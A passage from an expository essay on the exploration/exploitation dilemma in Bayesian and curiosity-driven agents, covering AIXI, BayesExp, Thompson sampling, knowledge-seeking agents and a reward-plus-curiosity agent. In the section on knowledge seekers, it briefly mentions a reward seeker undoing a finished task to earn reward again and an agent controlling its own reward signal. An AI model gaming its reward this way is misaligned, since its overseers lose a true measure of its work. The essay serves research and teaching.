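Suppose a Bayes-optimal agent took the detour infinitely often. Each time, the true value of its policy would be at most 1/t, which shrinks to zero. A Bayesian agent's estimate of its own policy's value becomes accurate in the long run, so its estimates at those times would also have to shrink to zero. But μ is deterministic and nothing the agent observes contradicts it, so the agent's probability for μ never falls below its prior weight w(μ). The best policy in μ is still worth 1/2 even after many detours, so the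 agent's estimate for its best policy can't fall below w(μ)/2. This is a contradiction, so the agent can take the detour only finitely many times.

A second environment can match μ up to that time and then change so that the other action leads to rewards of 1. The agent has no evidence of the change and never looks for any. It keeps collecting 1/2 and stays 1/2 short of the best available value at every later step. Orseau calls this the "good enough effect".

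The proof relies on the fact that the agent's forecasts become accurate for the policy it follows but can remain wrong indefinitely about actions it doesn't take. A longer horizon helps in simpler settings. Leike cites a theorem of Hutter's that the Bayes-optimal agent is asymptotically optimal in Markov decision processes with finitely many states and no traps, provided its effective horizon keeps growing. Exploring the whole of such an environment takes a fixed number of steps, which is a vanishing share of the growing horizon. This reasoning doesn't carry over to the class of all computable environments, where something new can always become available after the agent has stopped exploring.

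### Why the agent need not call this a mistake

The agent's policy is optimal by its own standard, since no other policy has a higher expected reward under its mixture. In the bandit example, an agent that tried the arm again after the first miss would do better if the arm were good and worse if it were bad, and the expected loss is larger than the expected gain. With consistent discounting, the plan that was best at the start is still best, by the agent's own probabilities, at every point it reaches.

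Asymptotic optimality is also an odd standard for an agent that discounts the future. It requires the agent to keep testing for improvements that it thinks are very unlikely, even when it expects to lose reward by doing so, and it doesn't limit how much reward the agent loses before it performs well. Even an agent that has fallen into a trap, where every policy earns the same reward, counts as optimal, because it is compared only with the best policy available from its current position.

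This defence depends on the prior, however. If the agent's probabilities reflect how often such arms turn out to be good, then exploring more would lose reward on average. AIXI's prior is based on the length of the shortest program rather than on such frequencies. That length depends on the programming language, and with an unfortunate choice of language the agent will stick to almost any policy that earns it a little reward. A critic can therefore accept that AIXI acts optimally under its mixture but deny that this makes it a good agent.

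### Putting exploration back in

Several researchers have accepted the objection and added exploration to the Bayesian agent. Their agents are asymptotically optimal in some sense but are no longer Bayes-optimal.

Lattimore's BayesExp (2013) switches between two policies. It uses a series of thresholds, ε₁, ε₂ and so on, that shrink to zero. At step t, the agent

1. computes how much information about its environment it could expect to gain over the effective horizon if it acted only to gain information;
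2. if the answer exceeds εₜ, follows that information-seeking policy for the whole horizon;
3. otherwise takes one step of the Bayes-optimal policy for reward;
4. returns to step 1.

Suppose one pull is enough to show whether the untested arm is good, but the chance that it is good is only 1%. The agent's uncertainty about the arm is then about 0.08 bits. A Bayes-optimal agent with γ = 0.9 would never pull it. With thresholds of εₜ = 1/√t, BayesExp first pulls it at step 154, when the threshold drops below that uncertainty, even though by the agent's own probabilities the test lowers its expected discounted reward.

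The agent commits to a whole horizon in the second step because a shorter test may reveal nothing. Leike describes environments in which a reward lies at the end of a long path, and an agent that turns back early learns nothing from the attempt. Since the path may open at any time, the agent has to walk it infinitely often. If the agent's horizon doesn't grow too fast, BayesExp meets a weak form of asymptotic optimality, in which the shortfall averaged over the agent's whole life goes to zero.

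Thompson sampling also extends to general environments. The agent draws one environment at random from its posterior, follows the best policy for that environment for one effective horizon, and draws again. It never computes the value of information. If the drawn environment is more rewarding than the true one, the agent receives less reward than expected, and that environment's posterior probability falls. If the drawn environment is less rewarding, acting on it may teach the agent nothing, but the agent sometimes draws a better hypothesis, and the higher rewards it then receives lower the probability of the pessimistic one. Leike proves that the agent's expected shortfall goes to zero, with no condition on how it discounts. The agent can still make serious mistakes infinitely often, as long as they become increasingly rare.

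Thompson sampling can lose much more reward than the Bayes-optimal agent. Leike considers a bandit with n + 1 arms, in which the first arm gives a reward of 1 − ε, one unknown arm among the other n gives 1, and the rest give 0. For small ε, the Bayes-optimal agent stays with the first arm and loses εn over n pulls. Thompson sampling always acts on some hypothesis about which arm is best, so it tries about half of the unknown arms before finding it and loses about n/2. With 100 unknown arms and ε = 0.001, the Bayes-optimal agent loses 0.1 and Thompson sampling loses about 50.

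Aslanides saw a similar pattern in simulation. The agents searched a maze on a 10-by-10 grid for the one tile that gave a large reward, which it did three times out of four. Thompson sampling made much slower initial progress than an approximation of AIXI, and in 50 runs it never found the tile within the first 50 steps. It still did far better than a standard learning algorithm that explored at random. But the AIXI approximation sometimes searched for too long. When its model treated the tiles as independent, finding the rewarding tile was no evidence that the others were empty, so the agent kept searching and collected less reward than a version whose model allowed only one such tile.

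Cohen, Catt and Hutter (2019), in *A Strongly Asymptotically Optimal Agent in General Environments*, wanted a stronger guarantee that the shortfall goes to zero with probability 1, without occasionally rising again. Lattimore and Hutter had shown in 2011 that no deterministic policy can achieve this in all computable environments. AIXI is deterministic, so this rules it out for a second reason. A random policy can achieve it, because its probability of exploring can fall to zero while it still explores infinitely often, as happens when an agent explores with probability 1/t at step t.

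Their "inquisitive" agent considers an expedition of every length m, which is the m-step plan with the highest expected information gain. At every step it may start an expedition or take the next step of one that began earlier. The probability of acting on a given expedition is the smaller of 1/(m²(m + 1)) and a constant times the expedition's expected information gain. Otherwise the agent acts to maximize expected reward. The first term keeps the probabilities from adding up to more than 1, and the second makes exploration die out as the agent runs out of things to learn.

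Unlike BayesExp, the agent doesn't commit to an expedition. To complete one, it has to choose the same expedition again at each step, so the chance of completing a given three-step expedition through these draws is at most (1/36)³, or about one in 47,000. Cohen and colleagues accept this inefficiency because committing to long expeditions would make the agent's value collapse repeatedly. Since the agent always has some chance of completing every informative expedition, its predictions eventually become accurate for all courses of action. Its prior has finite entropy, so there is only a finite amount to learn, and the probability of exploring goes to zero. The theorem requires that the agent's effective horizon stay bounded and that its hypothesis class include the true environment.

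None of these agents is guaranteed low regret in every environment. Leike's example is a choice between two doors, one of which leads to a reward of 1 forever and the other to 0 forever. Whichever door a policy takes first, there is an environment in which that door leads to 0. But if the environment always allows recovery from mistakes, and the discounting meets some mild conditions, Thompson sampling's average regret per step goes to zero.

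### Exploration from a greedy objective

Researchers have recently trained networks only to maximise reward, without computing an optimal plan, to see whether exploration appears. *Exploitation Is All You Need... for Exploration* (Rentschler and Roberts, 2025) proposes three conditions for it to appear: tasks repeat, so early discoveries remain useful; the agent remembers those discoveries; and training credits an action with rewards that arrive much later. The two-arm calculation depends on the same conditions, since testing an arm is useless if the arm changes after every pull, if the agent forgets the result, or if it counts only the next reward.

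They trained a language model with 3 billion parameters to estimate the value of each action from a record of past play, and had it take the action with the highest estimate. Each task lasted a random number of episodes before a new one replaced it. On a scale where random play scores 0 and an agent that knows the best arm scores 1, the model scored 0.70 on three-armed bandits that lasted 30 episodes on average. Thompson sampling scored 0.61 and epsilon-greedy 0.50. The model's score fell to 0.04 when the task changed after every episode, and to −0.05 with a memory of only 32 tokens. Results were similar in a grid game where the model had to find a goal without falling into holes. It scored 0.67 under the best conditions and about zero when tasks did not repeat or its memory was short.

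The evidence for the third condition was weaker. When training ignored all rewards from later episodes, the score in the grid game dropped from 0.67 to 0.41, but the score on bandits hardly changed. Optimal planning can't explain the bandit result, because an agent that counts only the present episode has no reason to give up reward now for information it would use in later ones. Rentschler and Roberts suggest that the model was doing something like Thompson sampling, with choices that varied widely while it had little experience of a task and varied less later.

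It is unclear how much of this exploration came from greed alone. The training data consisted of games played with uniformly random actions, so the model learned from exploring that the researchers had already done. They also filled its memory with random play before each test, and a model that always takes its top-rated action needs some outside source of early variety. They inferred exploration mainly from total reward, which doesn't show how much of the gain came from the model deliberately testing actions. The experiments do support the narrower claim that a policy can learn from reward alone when to explore, once its training data cover enough of the alternatives.

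*Emergent Exploration* draws the same distinction between exploration in the finished policy and exploration during training. An optimal policy explores because exploring earns reward, but a learner that never tries the right actions in training may not reach such a policy. The post therefore does not dismiss methods designed to encourage exploration.

*A Model-Free Universal AI* (Kim and Lee, 2026) also relies on built-in exploration. Its agent, AIQI, uses Bayesian learning to predict its own future return after each possible action, and takes the action with the highest prediction. Unlike AIXI, which plans by predicting what its environment will do, AIQI builds no model of the environment. Kim and Lee prove that, with suitable settings, AIQI's long-run shortfall stays below any chosen positive margin. The proof assumes that the agent's hypotheses include the true distribution of its own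 returns, a demanding condition because those returns depend on the agent's own predictions.

But Kim and Lee's AIQI isn't purely greedy, because at every step it takes a random action with a fixed probability τ, however much it has learned. AIXI isn't asymptotically optimal even though it plans perfectly. AIQI doesn't plan at all, but it can come arbitrarily close to asymptotic optimality because it never stops exploring at random. It can't reach the optimum exactly, since some of its random actions will always be bad.

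### The cost that remains

An agent that plans optimally has no conflict between seeking information and seeking reward, because it values information only as a means to later reward. Calling some of its arm pulls exploration is then only a choice of description.

The Bayes-optimal agent still loses reward because it doesn't know which arm is better. With ten pulls and a 40% chance that the untested arm is good, an agent that knew the truth would earn 7 on average. The Bayes-optimal agent earns 6.7, because six times out of ten the arm it tests is bad and it loses the 0.5 it would have earned from the other arm. With fifty pulls and a 1% chance, it never tests the arm, so it misses out on 25 whenever the arm is good, an average loss of 0.25. No plan based on the same beliefs has a smaller expected loss. To avoid the loss, the agent would have to know which arm is better before it pulls either,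 or value something other than reward.

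## The view that for a knowledge seeker exploration is exploitation

Orseau proved in 2010 that AIXI can stop exploring too early. A year later, Orseau's *Universal Knowledge-Seeking Agents* (2011) proposed an agent whose only goal is to find out how its environment works, not to gain reward.

Orseau's reasons were partly practical. In his paper, published in the conference volume *Algorithmic Learning Theory* (2011), he argues that a reward seeker depends on a teacher to define its rewards, which is hard to do well. For example, the agent might undo a finished task to earn the reward again. He also saw AIXI's failure as a hint that the difficulty lies in reinforcement learning itself, because he held that no other learner could do better on average.

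Laurent Orseau thinks an agent without rewards also escapes the exploration/exploitation dilemma. In an interview with Muehlhauser (2013), *Laurent Orseau on Artificial General Intelligence*, he said that for a knowledge seeker "exploration is exploitation". Leike and Aslanides both restated the claim in 2016.

### The argument in steps

The argument has three premises:

1. An agent exploits when it follows the policy with the highest expected utility, given its present beliefs.
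2. An agent explores as well as it can when it follows the policy with the highest expected information gain, given its present beliefs.
3. A knowledge seeker's utility is its information gain.

If the third premise holds, the first two describe the same calculation, with the same beliefs and the same horizon. The same policy is therefore best for both exploration and exploitation, and the agent never has to give up some of one to get more of the other.

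The first premise extends the usual definition of exploitation from reward to any utility. The second, that exploring means acting to learn, is more open to doubt, and the argument fails without it. Many algorithms explore by acting at random or by trying whatever they have tried least, and a knowledge seeker does neither. If it is already sure that a coin is fair, it has no reason to toss the coin even once, because it would learn nothing about the coin from the result. So if trying any untried action counts as exploration, a knowledge seeker sometimes chooses not to explore.

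The third premise is a design choice, but it requires a measure of information that the agent can increase only by learning. If the agent could increase the measure in some other way, its best policy might not be the one that teaches it the most, and exploitation would then differ from exploration.

Orseau argues that knowledge is harder to fake than reward. An agent that controls its reward signal can give itself as much reward as it likes, but it can't gain knowledge by planting a message for itself to find, because it already knows what the message says. Orseau told Muehlhauser that knowledge-seeking might be the only non-trivial utility function with this property, though he wasn't completely sure.

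A Bayes-optimal reward seeker has no conflict of aims either, because it maximises a single utility function and values information only as a means to reward. One could therefore object that the argument is true by definition of any agent with a single utility function. But because a reward seeker values information only as a means, it may choose to stay ignorant. With fifty pulls left and a 1% chance that the untested arm is good, it never tests that arm. A knowledge seeker tests it at once, because it expects to learn 0.08 bits from the test and nothing from the safe arm. It would do the same with a single pull left, when a reward seeker has no use for information.

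The argument is about more than terminology. A reward seeker can do what is best by its own standard and still not learn something it could easily have learned, whereas a knowledge seeker has reason to skip it only if it would learn more by spending the same time on something else.

Orseau calls pure exploration the only meaningful way to unify exploration and exploitation. He says that an agent that only exploits either gets very little reward or must know its environment from the start. He also describes the result as a union of epistemic rationality (forming accurate beliefs) and instrumental rationality (achieving one's goals).

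A knowledge seeker still uses what it knows. If it has learned how to open a door, it can use the door to reach a room it hasn't seen. Orseau expects a capable agent of this kind would build tools and design experiments, and he suggests one could regard it as an optimal scientist.

### Information gain as a utility

Formally, a knowledge seeker is a Bayesian agent with a different quantity in its value function. The utility of a percept e is the amount by which it lowers the entropy of the agent's beliefs:

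u(e) = Ent(w) − Ent(w | e)

Here w stands for the agent's probabilities before the percept and w | e for its probabilities afterwards. The agent chooses the policy π that maximises

V(π) = E[ Σₖ γₖ uₖ ]

where the expectation is taken under the mixture ξ, and uₖ has replaced the reward rₖ. The agent still observes any rewards in its percepts, but it treats them as evidence. A payout of 1 from the untested arm is useful to it because it shows that the arm is good, and a payout of 0 would be just as useful.

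*Universal knowledge-seeking agents for stochastic environments* (Orseau, Lattimore and Hutter, 2013) introduced the agent that seeks information in this sense and named it KL-KSA. Aslanides credits the agent to *Universal knowledge-seeking agents* (Orseau, 2014), the journal version of the earlier paper, but the 2013 paper had already defined it. "KL" stands for the Kullback-Leibler divergence, the measure of evidence behind the Lai-Robbins bound. It is in the name because the agent's expected information gain is an average of such divergences.

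Aslanides gives the derivation. The agent doesn't know which percept an action will bring, so it weights each possible gain by the mixture's probability for that percept:

E[u] = Σₑ ξ(e) · [Ent(w) − Ent(w | e)]

Writing out the two entropies gives

E[u] = Σₑ ξ(e) · Σν [ w(ν | e) · log₂ w(ν | e) − w(ν) · log₂ w(ν) ]

By Bayes' rule, ξ(e) · w(ν | e) equals w(ν) · ν(e). Each hypothesis also gives its percepts probabilities that add up to 1, so the two terms combine into

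E[u] = Σν w(ν) · Σₑ ν(e) · log₂ [ w(ν | e) / w(ν) ]

Bayes' rule also says that the ratio inside the logarithm equals ν(e) / ξ(e). The result is

E[u] = Σν w(ν) · KL(ν ‖ ξ)

where KL(ν ‖ ξ) is the divergence, in bits, between what hypothesis ν predicts for the action and what the mixture predicts.

An action is therefore informative to the extent that the hypotheses the agent takes seriously disagree with their average forecast. If they all make the same prediction, every divergence is zero and the agent learns nothing from the action, however random its outcome. A divergence is never negative, so the agent never expects to lose information by acting. However, a single percept that contradicts the agent's beliefs can leave it less certain than before.

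If all m steps in the horizon count equally, the intermediate entropies cancel and the total utility is the entropy at the start minus the entropy at the end, so it can't exceed the agent's initial uncertainty. A knowledge seeker that starts with one bit of uncertainty can gain at most one bit, whereas a reward seeker can collect reward for as long as it acts.

The agent may not be able to gain even that one bit. As Aslanides points out, some hypotheses make the same predictions about everything the agent can observe for now. For example, an agent that thinks emeralds might be green until next Tuesday and blue afterwards can't rule this out before Tuesday.

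### Two arms and a coin

The formula gives the same result as before for the two arms. Under the mixture, the probability that the untested arm gives a payout of 1 is 0.4. The "good" hypothesis puts that probability at 1, so its divergence from the mixture is log₂(1/0.4), or about 1.32 bits. For "bad" the divergence is log₂(1/0.6), or about 0.74 bits. Weighting these by 0.4 and 0.6 gives the first pull a value of 0.971 bits. After that pull the agent knows what the arm is, so further pulls have no value, and the safe arm has none from the start.

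Information usually arrives more gradually. Suppose the agent can also toss a coin that lands heads with probability 0.9 or with probability 0.1, and it considers these equally likely. The mixture gives heads a probability of 0.5, and each hypothesis has a divergence of

0.9 · log₂(0.9/0.5) + 0.1 · log₂(0.1/0.5) ≈ 0.531

so the first toss is worth 0.531 bits.

If the first toss lands heads, the agent becomes 90% sure that the coin favours heads, and its uncertainty falls from 1 bit to 0.469. The second toss then has an 82% chance of landing heads, which would lower the uncertainty to 0.095 bits, and an 18% chance of landing tails, which would return it to 1 bit. The expected gain from the second toss is therefore 0.82 × 0.374 − 0.18 × 0.531, or 0.211 bits. It is the same if the first toss lands tails. Before any tosses, the expected gain from the third is 0.120 bits, and the total expected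 gain approaches the initial 1 bit of uncertainty as the number of tosses grows.

A knowledge seeker that discounts the future would pull the untested arm first, for 0.971 bits, and then toss the coin. If it had two such coins, it would toss one and then switch to the other, because the first would now be worth 0.211 bits and the second still 0.531. Orseau told Muehlhauser that he expected the 2013 agent to behave this way, leaving a source of information for a while and returning to it later. Every source in these examples gives its information at once, so the agent can take the largest gain at each step. It needs to plan further ahead when information is delayed.

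The agent doesn't need a rule for when to explore, such as random moves, confidence bounds or a schedule that reduces exploration over time. As it becomes more certain about an arm or a coin, it has less reason to choose it again.

### Surprise without information

The agents in Orseau's 2011 paper used a different measure. They sought percepts that their mixture considered improbable. There are two versions, with the utilities

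Shannon agent: u(e) = −log₂ ξ(e)

Square agent: u(e) = −ξ(e)

Both utilities increase as the percept becomes less probable. The Shannon agent's expected utility is the entropy of its own forecast, and the Square agent's is minus the sum of the squared probabilities. Both agents therefore seek situations whose outcome they can't predict.

This works if the environment is deterministic. Each hypothesis then predicts one percept for a given action, so the agent is unsure what will happen only if it is unsure which hypothesis is true. The percept it receives rules out every hypothesis that predicted a different one.

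In a random environment, a percept can be improbable even to an agent that knows everything about how its environment works. Splitting the logarithm in the formula for expected information gain separates the two sources of surprise:

Ent(ξ) = Σν w(ν) · KL(ν ‖ ξ) + Σν w(ν) · Ent(ν)

The left side is the expected surprise. The first term on the right is the expected information gain, and the second is noise, the average uncertainty about the next percept that would remain if the agent knew which hypothesis was true. On the first toss of the coin above, the expected surprise is 1 bit, of which 0.531 is information gain and 0.469 is noise. As the agent learns which way the coin leans, the expected information gain shrinks towards zero while the noise stays at 0.469.

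The agent now also has a second coin, which it knows to be fair. Every toss has a surprise of 1 bit, all of it noise. The table gives the expected utility of using each device for the first time.

| Action | KL-KSA | Shannon agent | Square agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safe arm | 0 | 0 | −1 |
| Untested arm | 0.971 | 0.971 | −0.52 |
| Coin with unknown bias | 0.531 | 1 | −0.5 |
| Fair coin | 0 | 1 | −0.5 |

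Only the KL-KSA begins with the untested arm. The Shannon and Square agents slightly prefer the fair coin, and they will never find out whether the arm is good, because the fair coin stays equally unpredictable however often they toss it. They rate the two coins equally at first, but after one toss the biased coin becomes more predictable and they prefer the fair one.

The gap widens as the number of possible noise outcomes grows. A screen that shows one of 1,000 equally likely pictures gives the Shannon agent about 10 bits of surprise per step. The first attempt to open a lock with an unknown code of 20 binary digits has about one chance in a million of success, so it yields only 0.00002 bits. The Shannon agent would therefore watch the screen forever. The KL-KSA would still try codes, because it gains 0.00002 bits from the attempt and nothing from the screen.

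Orseau acknowledged the problem to Muehlhauser, saying that the 2011 agent works only in deterministic environments, that it may mistake noise for information and stare at a detuned television forever, and that one could regard this as a form of self-delusion. The earlier argument that an agent can't fake knowledge therefore holds for the KL-KSA but not for an agent that seeks surprise. The Shannon agent only has to find a source of noise and doesn't need to tamper with anything.

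Rewarding accurate prediction would be the opposite mistake. An agent with that goal would pull the safe arm forever, because it can predict the outcome perfectly. Orseau gives the example of an agent that jumps into a trap where it observes the same thing whatever it does. Its predictions there are always right, but it can't learn anything more about the rest of the environment, so a knowledge seeker would gain nothing by jumping in.

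Whether exploration is exploitation for a knowledge seeker depends on which measure of knowledge the agent maximises. The claim is true of an agent that maximises information gain. However, an agent that maximises surprise in a random environment is exploiting but not exploring when it watches noise.

### Three agents in a maze

Aslanides tested all three agents in simulated mazes, including one with a source of noise next to the starting position. On each step there, the agent received a percept chosen at random from a set so large that any one percept was less probable than anything the agent expected to find elsewhere. The Shannon and Square agents stayed at the noise source and stopped exploring, while the KL-KSA ignored it and explored the maze normally.

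Aslanides designed the maze to defeat the two entropy-seeking agents, so the experiment illustrates the theory more than it tests it. A second experiment used the 10-by-10 maze in which Aslanides also compared AIXI with Thompson sampling. This maze had no added noise source, so the only randomness came from the rewarding tile. Aslanides ran each agent 50 times with each of the two models, one with independent tiles and one with a single rewarding tile. The table shows the mean and standard deviation of the percentage of reachable tiles that each agent had visited after 200 steps.

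| Agent | Independent tiles | One rewarding tile |
|---|---|---|
| KL-KSA | 98.8 ± 0.9 | 77.2 ± 20.6 |
| Square | 86.9 ± 7.8 | 66.2 ± 27.4 |
| Shannon | 72.7 ± 10.0 | 65.9 ± 29.6 |

The KL-KSA visited the most tiles with both models, but the second column is weaker evidence than it looks. An agent that assumes there is only one rewarding tile has nothing left to learn once it finds that tile. Every action is then worth zero to the KL-KSA, so it wanders at random. The other two agents stay on the rewarding tile, which is now the only thing they can't predict. Aslanides attributes at least part of the KL-KSA's lead to this wandering, which isn't the kind of exploration the argument is about.

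The same result shows that visiting tiles and gaining information are different goals. The KL-KSA left almost a quarter of the maze unvisited on average, which was consistent with its goal of gaining information. In the runs where it found the rewarding tile early, there was nothing more to learn from the unvisited tiles, according to its model. With the other model, finding one rewarding tile gave the agent no information about the rest, and it went on to visit nearly all of them.

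The first column is more informative, although the Shannon agent's low score there has a second possible cause. Its utility has no upper limit, because there is no limit to how improbable an event can be. The planning method requires the range of possible utilities, and Aslanides suspects that a wrong estimate of this range made the agent plan poorly. The Square agent's utility is bounded, so the comparison between 98.8% and 86.9% is fairer. That comparison is still inexact. Calculating the full entropy of the KL-KSA's beliefs about independent tiles took too long, so Aslanides used a simpler quantity based on the probability that each tile is the rewarding one.

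### What the theorems guarantee

The simulations use small environments and short runs. The theorems concern long-run behavior in very large classes of environments, including the class of all computable ones.

For these agents, asymptotic optimality concerns information or surprise instead of reward. It compares the agent with the policy that would obtain the most of that utility in the true environment, and the strong form again requires the agent's shortfall to go to zero with probability 1.

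In 2011, Orseau proved that the Square agent is strongly asymptotically optimal, but only for a certain class of horizon functions, which determine how far ahead the agent plans at each age. In the same paper, Orseau promised only to show some of the Shannon agent's properties. Aslanides's later summary covers both agents, cites the 2014 version and doesn't mention the condition on the horizon. Both accounts restrict the result to deterministic environments, where surprise and information coincide.

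Orseau and colleagues removed that restriction in their 2013 paper by defining the KL-KSA for any countable class of random environments and any prior. They show that it doesn't treat noise as information, that it avoids actions which lead into inescapable traps, and that its predictions become accurate even for actions it doesn't choose. Aslanides states the corresponding theorem as asymptotic optimality with respect to information gain.

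AIXI has no such guarantee about the actions it passes up. A simplified argument, for an agent with geometric discounting and a prior of finite entropy, shows why a knowledge seeker does better:

1. The agent can't expect to gain more information over its whole life than the entropy it started with. The amount it still expects to gain must therefore shrink towards zero.
2. The agent always follows the policy with the highest expected gain. If even this policy promises almost nothing, every other policy must promise almost nothing too.
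3. The expected gain of a policy is the weighted average divergence between the hypotheses and the mixture. If this is close to zero for every policy, then every hypothesis that still has substantial weight agrees with the mixture about what each policy would bring.
4. The true environment keeps a substantial weight, so the mixture's forecasts must be close to the truth for every policy, including those the agent never follows.

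The second step doesn't work for AIXI. AIXI follows the policy with the highest expected reward, so even when it has nothing more to learn from that policy, it might still learn a great deal from a different one. In Leike's example, the detour that AIXI no longer takes could show that the environment has changed. A knowledge seeker whose prior allowed for such a change would have a reason to take the detour.

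This theorem is the best support for the collapse argument. The definitions alone show only that a knowledge seeker has a single goal, which is also true of AIXI. The theorem shows that an agent can learn how its environment responds to any policy just by pursuing this goal using what it already knows, with no extra exploration. A reward seeker needs something like BayesExp's bursts of exploration to get a comparable guarantee.

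Orseau places the knowledge seeker halfway between passive prediction and reinforcement learning. A passive predictor only watches a sequence. Solomonoff induction, the predictor on which AIXI's beliefs are based, makes roughly K errors, where K is the length in bits of the shortest program for the sequence. An agent that has to act may do far worse. Orseau notes that for some simple classes of environments, no learning agent can be sure of making fewer than 2^K errors. In the lock example, someone who watches another person enter the 20-digit code and guesses each digit beforehand makes at most 20 mistakes, while someone who has to find the code by trying may need about a million attempts.

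A knowledge seeker also has to act, so it would need just as many attempts as a reward seeker. Removing rewards let Orseau prove that the agent eventually succeeds, but the proof puts no useful limit on how long that takes.

Asymptotic optimality is also a weaker guarantee for information than it may seem, because the best possible information gain goes to zero as the agent learns. Even a bad policy then falls only slightly short of the best one. The guarantee still rules out an agent that stops learning while there is plenty left to learn, because the best possible gain would then stay well above zero. But an agent that wastes a million steps before learning can satisfy it just as well as one that learns quickly. The result about predicting untaken actions is more useful because it describes what the agent ends up knowing.

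### The conflict that disappears

In a two-armed bandit, a reward seeker has to weigh the immediate reward from a pull against the information it provides. A knowledge seeker ranks the arms only by the information they provide, so it doesn't have to convert bits into reward, and no action is better for its goal but worse for learning. On this view, a knowledge seeker doesn't face the dilemma in the sense of a conflict between aims.

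A knowledge seeker still has to plan by comparing possible futures, and each comparison takes more computation than it does for a reward seeker. A reward seeker can read the reward directly from a simulated percept, but, as Aslanides notes, a knowledge seeker has to calculate the entropy of its beliefs across all its hypotheses at every simulated step.

The knowledge seeker also still gives up reward. A reward seeker that tests the untested arm takes the same risk, but it then uses the result and keeps to the better arm. The knowledge seeker has nothing more to learn from either arm, so it has no preference between them, even though it knows which one gives more reward.

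## The view that separate drives for reward and information remove the dilemma

An agent with separate drives for reward and information might find the better arm, as a knowledge seeker does, and then keep pulling it, as a reward seeker would. In their August 2019 preprint *A way around the exploration-exploitation dilemma*, Peterson and Verstynen claim that such an agent can collect the most reward with no regret. In neuroscience, the theory of active inference also gives an agent both drives, but derives them from a single quantity.

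### Curiosity as a goal of its own

Peterson and Verstynen use the example of a bee in a meadow. On the usual account, the bee leaves a flower it knows because another might have more nectar. On their account, the bee explores only to learn about the meadow, and when it wants nectar it goes to the best flower it knows.

Peterson and Verstynen argue that reward and information differ in kind. A rat that shares a potato chip has less left for itself, but a student who shares an idea still has the idea. In a conference version of the paper (2019), they add that information loses its value once the agent has it. A student who knows the capital of the United States gains nothing from hearing it again, while a second potato chip is as good as the first.

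To value information without reference to reward, they measure how far an observation changes the agent's memory. They call this value E and require it to satisfy five axioms:

1. Memory: E depends only on how the observation changes the memory.
2. Novelty: E is zero if and only if the memory doesn't change.
3. Scholarship: E is never negative, even if what the agent learns later does it harm.
4. Specificity: if two observations change the memory by the same total amount, the one whose change is more concentrated has the higher E.
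5. Equilibrium: the agent must be able to learn from the observation, so that repeating it changes the memory less and less.

In *Embracing curiosity eliminates the exploration-exploitation dilemma*, a revised preprint that has not been peer reviewed, Peterson and Verstynen (2022) reduce the list of axioms to four, because novelty follows from the axiom of memory. The last axiom now requires E to fall below a fixed threshold in finite time.

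The axioms allow many formulas for E. A memory could be a list of places visited, a set of counts or a neural network. For their bandits, Peterson and Verstynen use a table of probabilities and let E be the Kullback-Leibler divergence between the new table and the old one. With a Bayesian memory, E has the same expected value as the knowledge seeker's information gain, but the two can differ on a single observation. Suppose an agent is 90% sure that a coin favours heads, and a toss that lands tails lowers its confidence to 50%. Its entropy rises by 0.53 bits, so its information gain is negative, but the divergence between its new and old memory is 0.74 bits, so E is positive.

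The axioms also don't require that what the agent learns be true. Peterson and Verstynen accept that learning fiction or disinformation therefore always has positive value, and they think this fits how people and animals behave. A knowledge seeker whose hypothesis class contains the true environment has a stronger guarantee, because its predictions eventually become accurate.

### The winner-take-all rule

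The agent has one policy for gaining information and another for gaining reward, and a simple rule decides which of them controls the next action. Rewards are either 0 or 1. After each action, the agent

1. notes the reward R it has just received and the value E of what it has just learned;
2. subtracts a boredom threshold η from E;
3. if the result is greater than R, takes the action with the highest estimated information value;
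4. otherwise, including when there is a tie, takes the action with the highest estimated reward.

In a typical bandit, one pull changes the memory by less than 1, so the agent pulls the best-known arm after a win and explores after a miss unless the last pull taught it too little to be interesting. The 2022 version describes this rule as a form of "win-stay, lose-switch", a strategy psychologists have long used to model human and animal choices.

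When rewards are sparse, curiosity controls the agent's choices most of the time, because most pulls earn nothing. If rewards were certain, the agent would never explore. Peterson and Verstynen therefore assume that the probability of a reward is always below 1. They suggest that a more natural solution would be for the agent to become sated.

The argument that the rule is optimal comes from job scheduling. When two jobs take equal time and have known, non-negative values, a scheduler gets the most value by always choosing the more valuable one. In a bandit, however, the agent doesn't know the value of its next action in advance. The proof assumes that the last value is the best predictor of the next one, on the grounds that the environment might change at any moment. This assumption is wrong for an arm with fixed odds, where the average of all past payouts is a better predictor than the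 last one.

A separate theorem shows that, given unlimited time, two policies that would each eventually become optimal alone still do so when they take turns under the rule. Boredom eventually ends exploration, and the agent then follows only the reward policy. But the theorem doesn't limit how much reward the agent loses before then, and Peterson and Verstynen note that the rule changes how fast each policy learns.

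### How the agent did on bandits

The 2019 simulations used four bandits and ran each agent 100 times. The competitors were epsilon-greedy, a version of epsilon-greedy whose ε shrinks over time, an agent that chose at random, and an agent that added a bonus for information to its reward. All but the random agent learned the value of each arm the same way. Peterson and Verstynen tuned every agent separately for each bandit. The table gives the best boredom threshold for their agent and the best weight β for the information bonus.

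| Bandit | Threshold η | Bonus weight β |
|---|---|---|
| One good arm, paying 80% of the time | 0.053 | 0.066 |
| The same, with a distractor paying 60% | 0.017 | 0.13 |
| Best arm pays 2% of the time, the rest 1% | 0.003 | 0.13 |
| 121 arms with irregular payouts | 0.0000000058 | 2.14 |

The competitors that learned earned about as much reward as the two-drive agent on three of the bandits, but the two-drive agent consistently earned more on the sparse bandit. Its reported regret was zero on three bandits and near zero on the sparse one, while most of the other agents had substantial regret on most tasks.

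In 2022, Peterson and Verstynen compared the total reward of eight agents on more varied tasks. Their agent matched or beat the others overall, but most of its gains were small. Its one large advantage was on a ten-armed bandit where the best arm's payouts fell over the first 20 pulls before recovering. The other agents did little better than chance there because the early losses led them to avoid that arm. An agent that explores without regard to reward has no such reason to avoid it.

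In another test, the agent was on a grid with 20 hidden sources of reward, each giving off a noisy scent. It reached the same final level of reward as an agent with an information bonus, but sooner.

### What "no regret" means

The claim of zero regret seems to contradict the Lai-Robbins bound, under which any agent that does well on every bandit has regret that keeps growing. The 2019 preprint defines regret as

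G = V̂ − Vₐ

where V̂ is the maximum value and Vₐ is the value the agent finds by exploring instead of exploiting. The definition doesn't specify whether "value" means reward alone.

If regret counts any expected loss of reward, this agent can't have zero regret. Peterson and Verstynen prove that its curiosity makes it visit every option. On the bandit with a distractor, it must therefore pull the 60% arm at least once, and each pull loses 0.2 rewards on average compared with the 80% arm.

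Zero regret is easy to achieve if value includes information. An agent that tries the untested arm, which has a 40% chance of being good, and finds it bad gives up the 0.5 that the safe arm would have paid, but it learns 0.74 bits. The winner-take-all rule counts only the larger of reward and information, so the agent scores 0.74 instead of 0.5 and its regret is zero.

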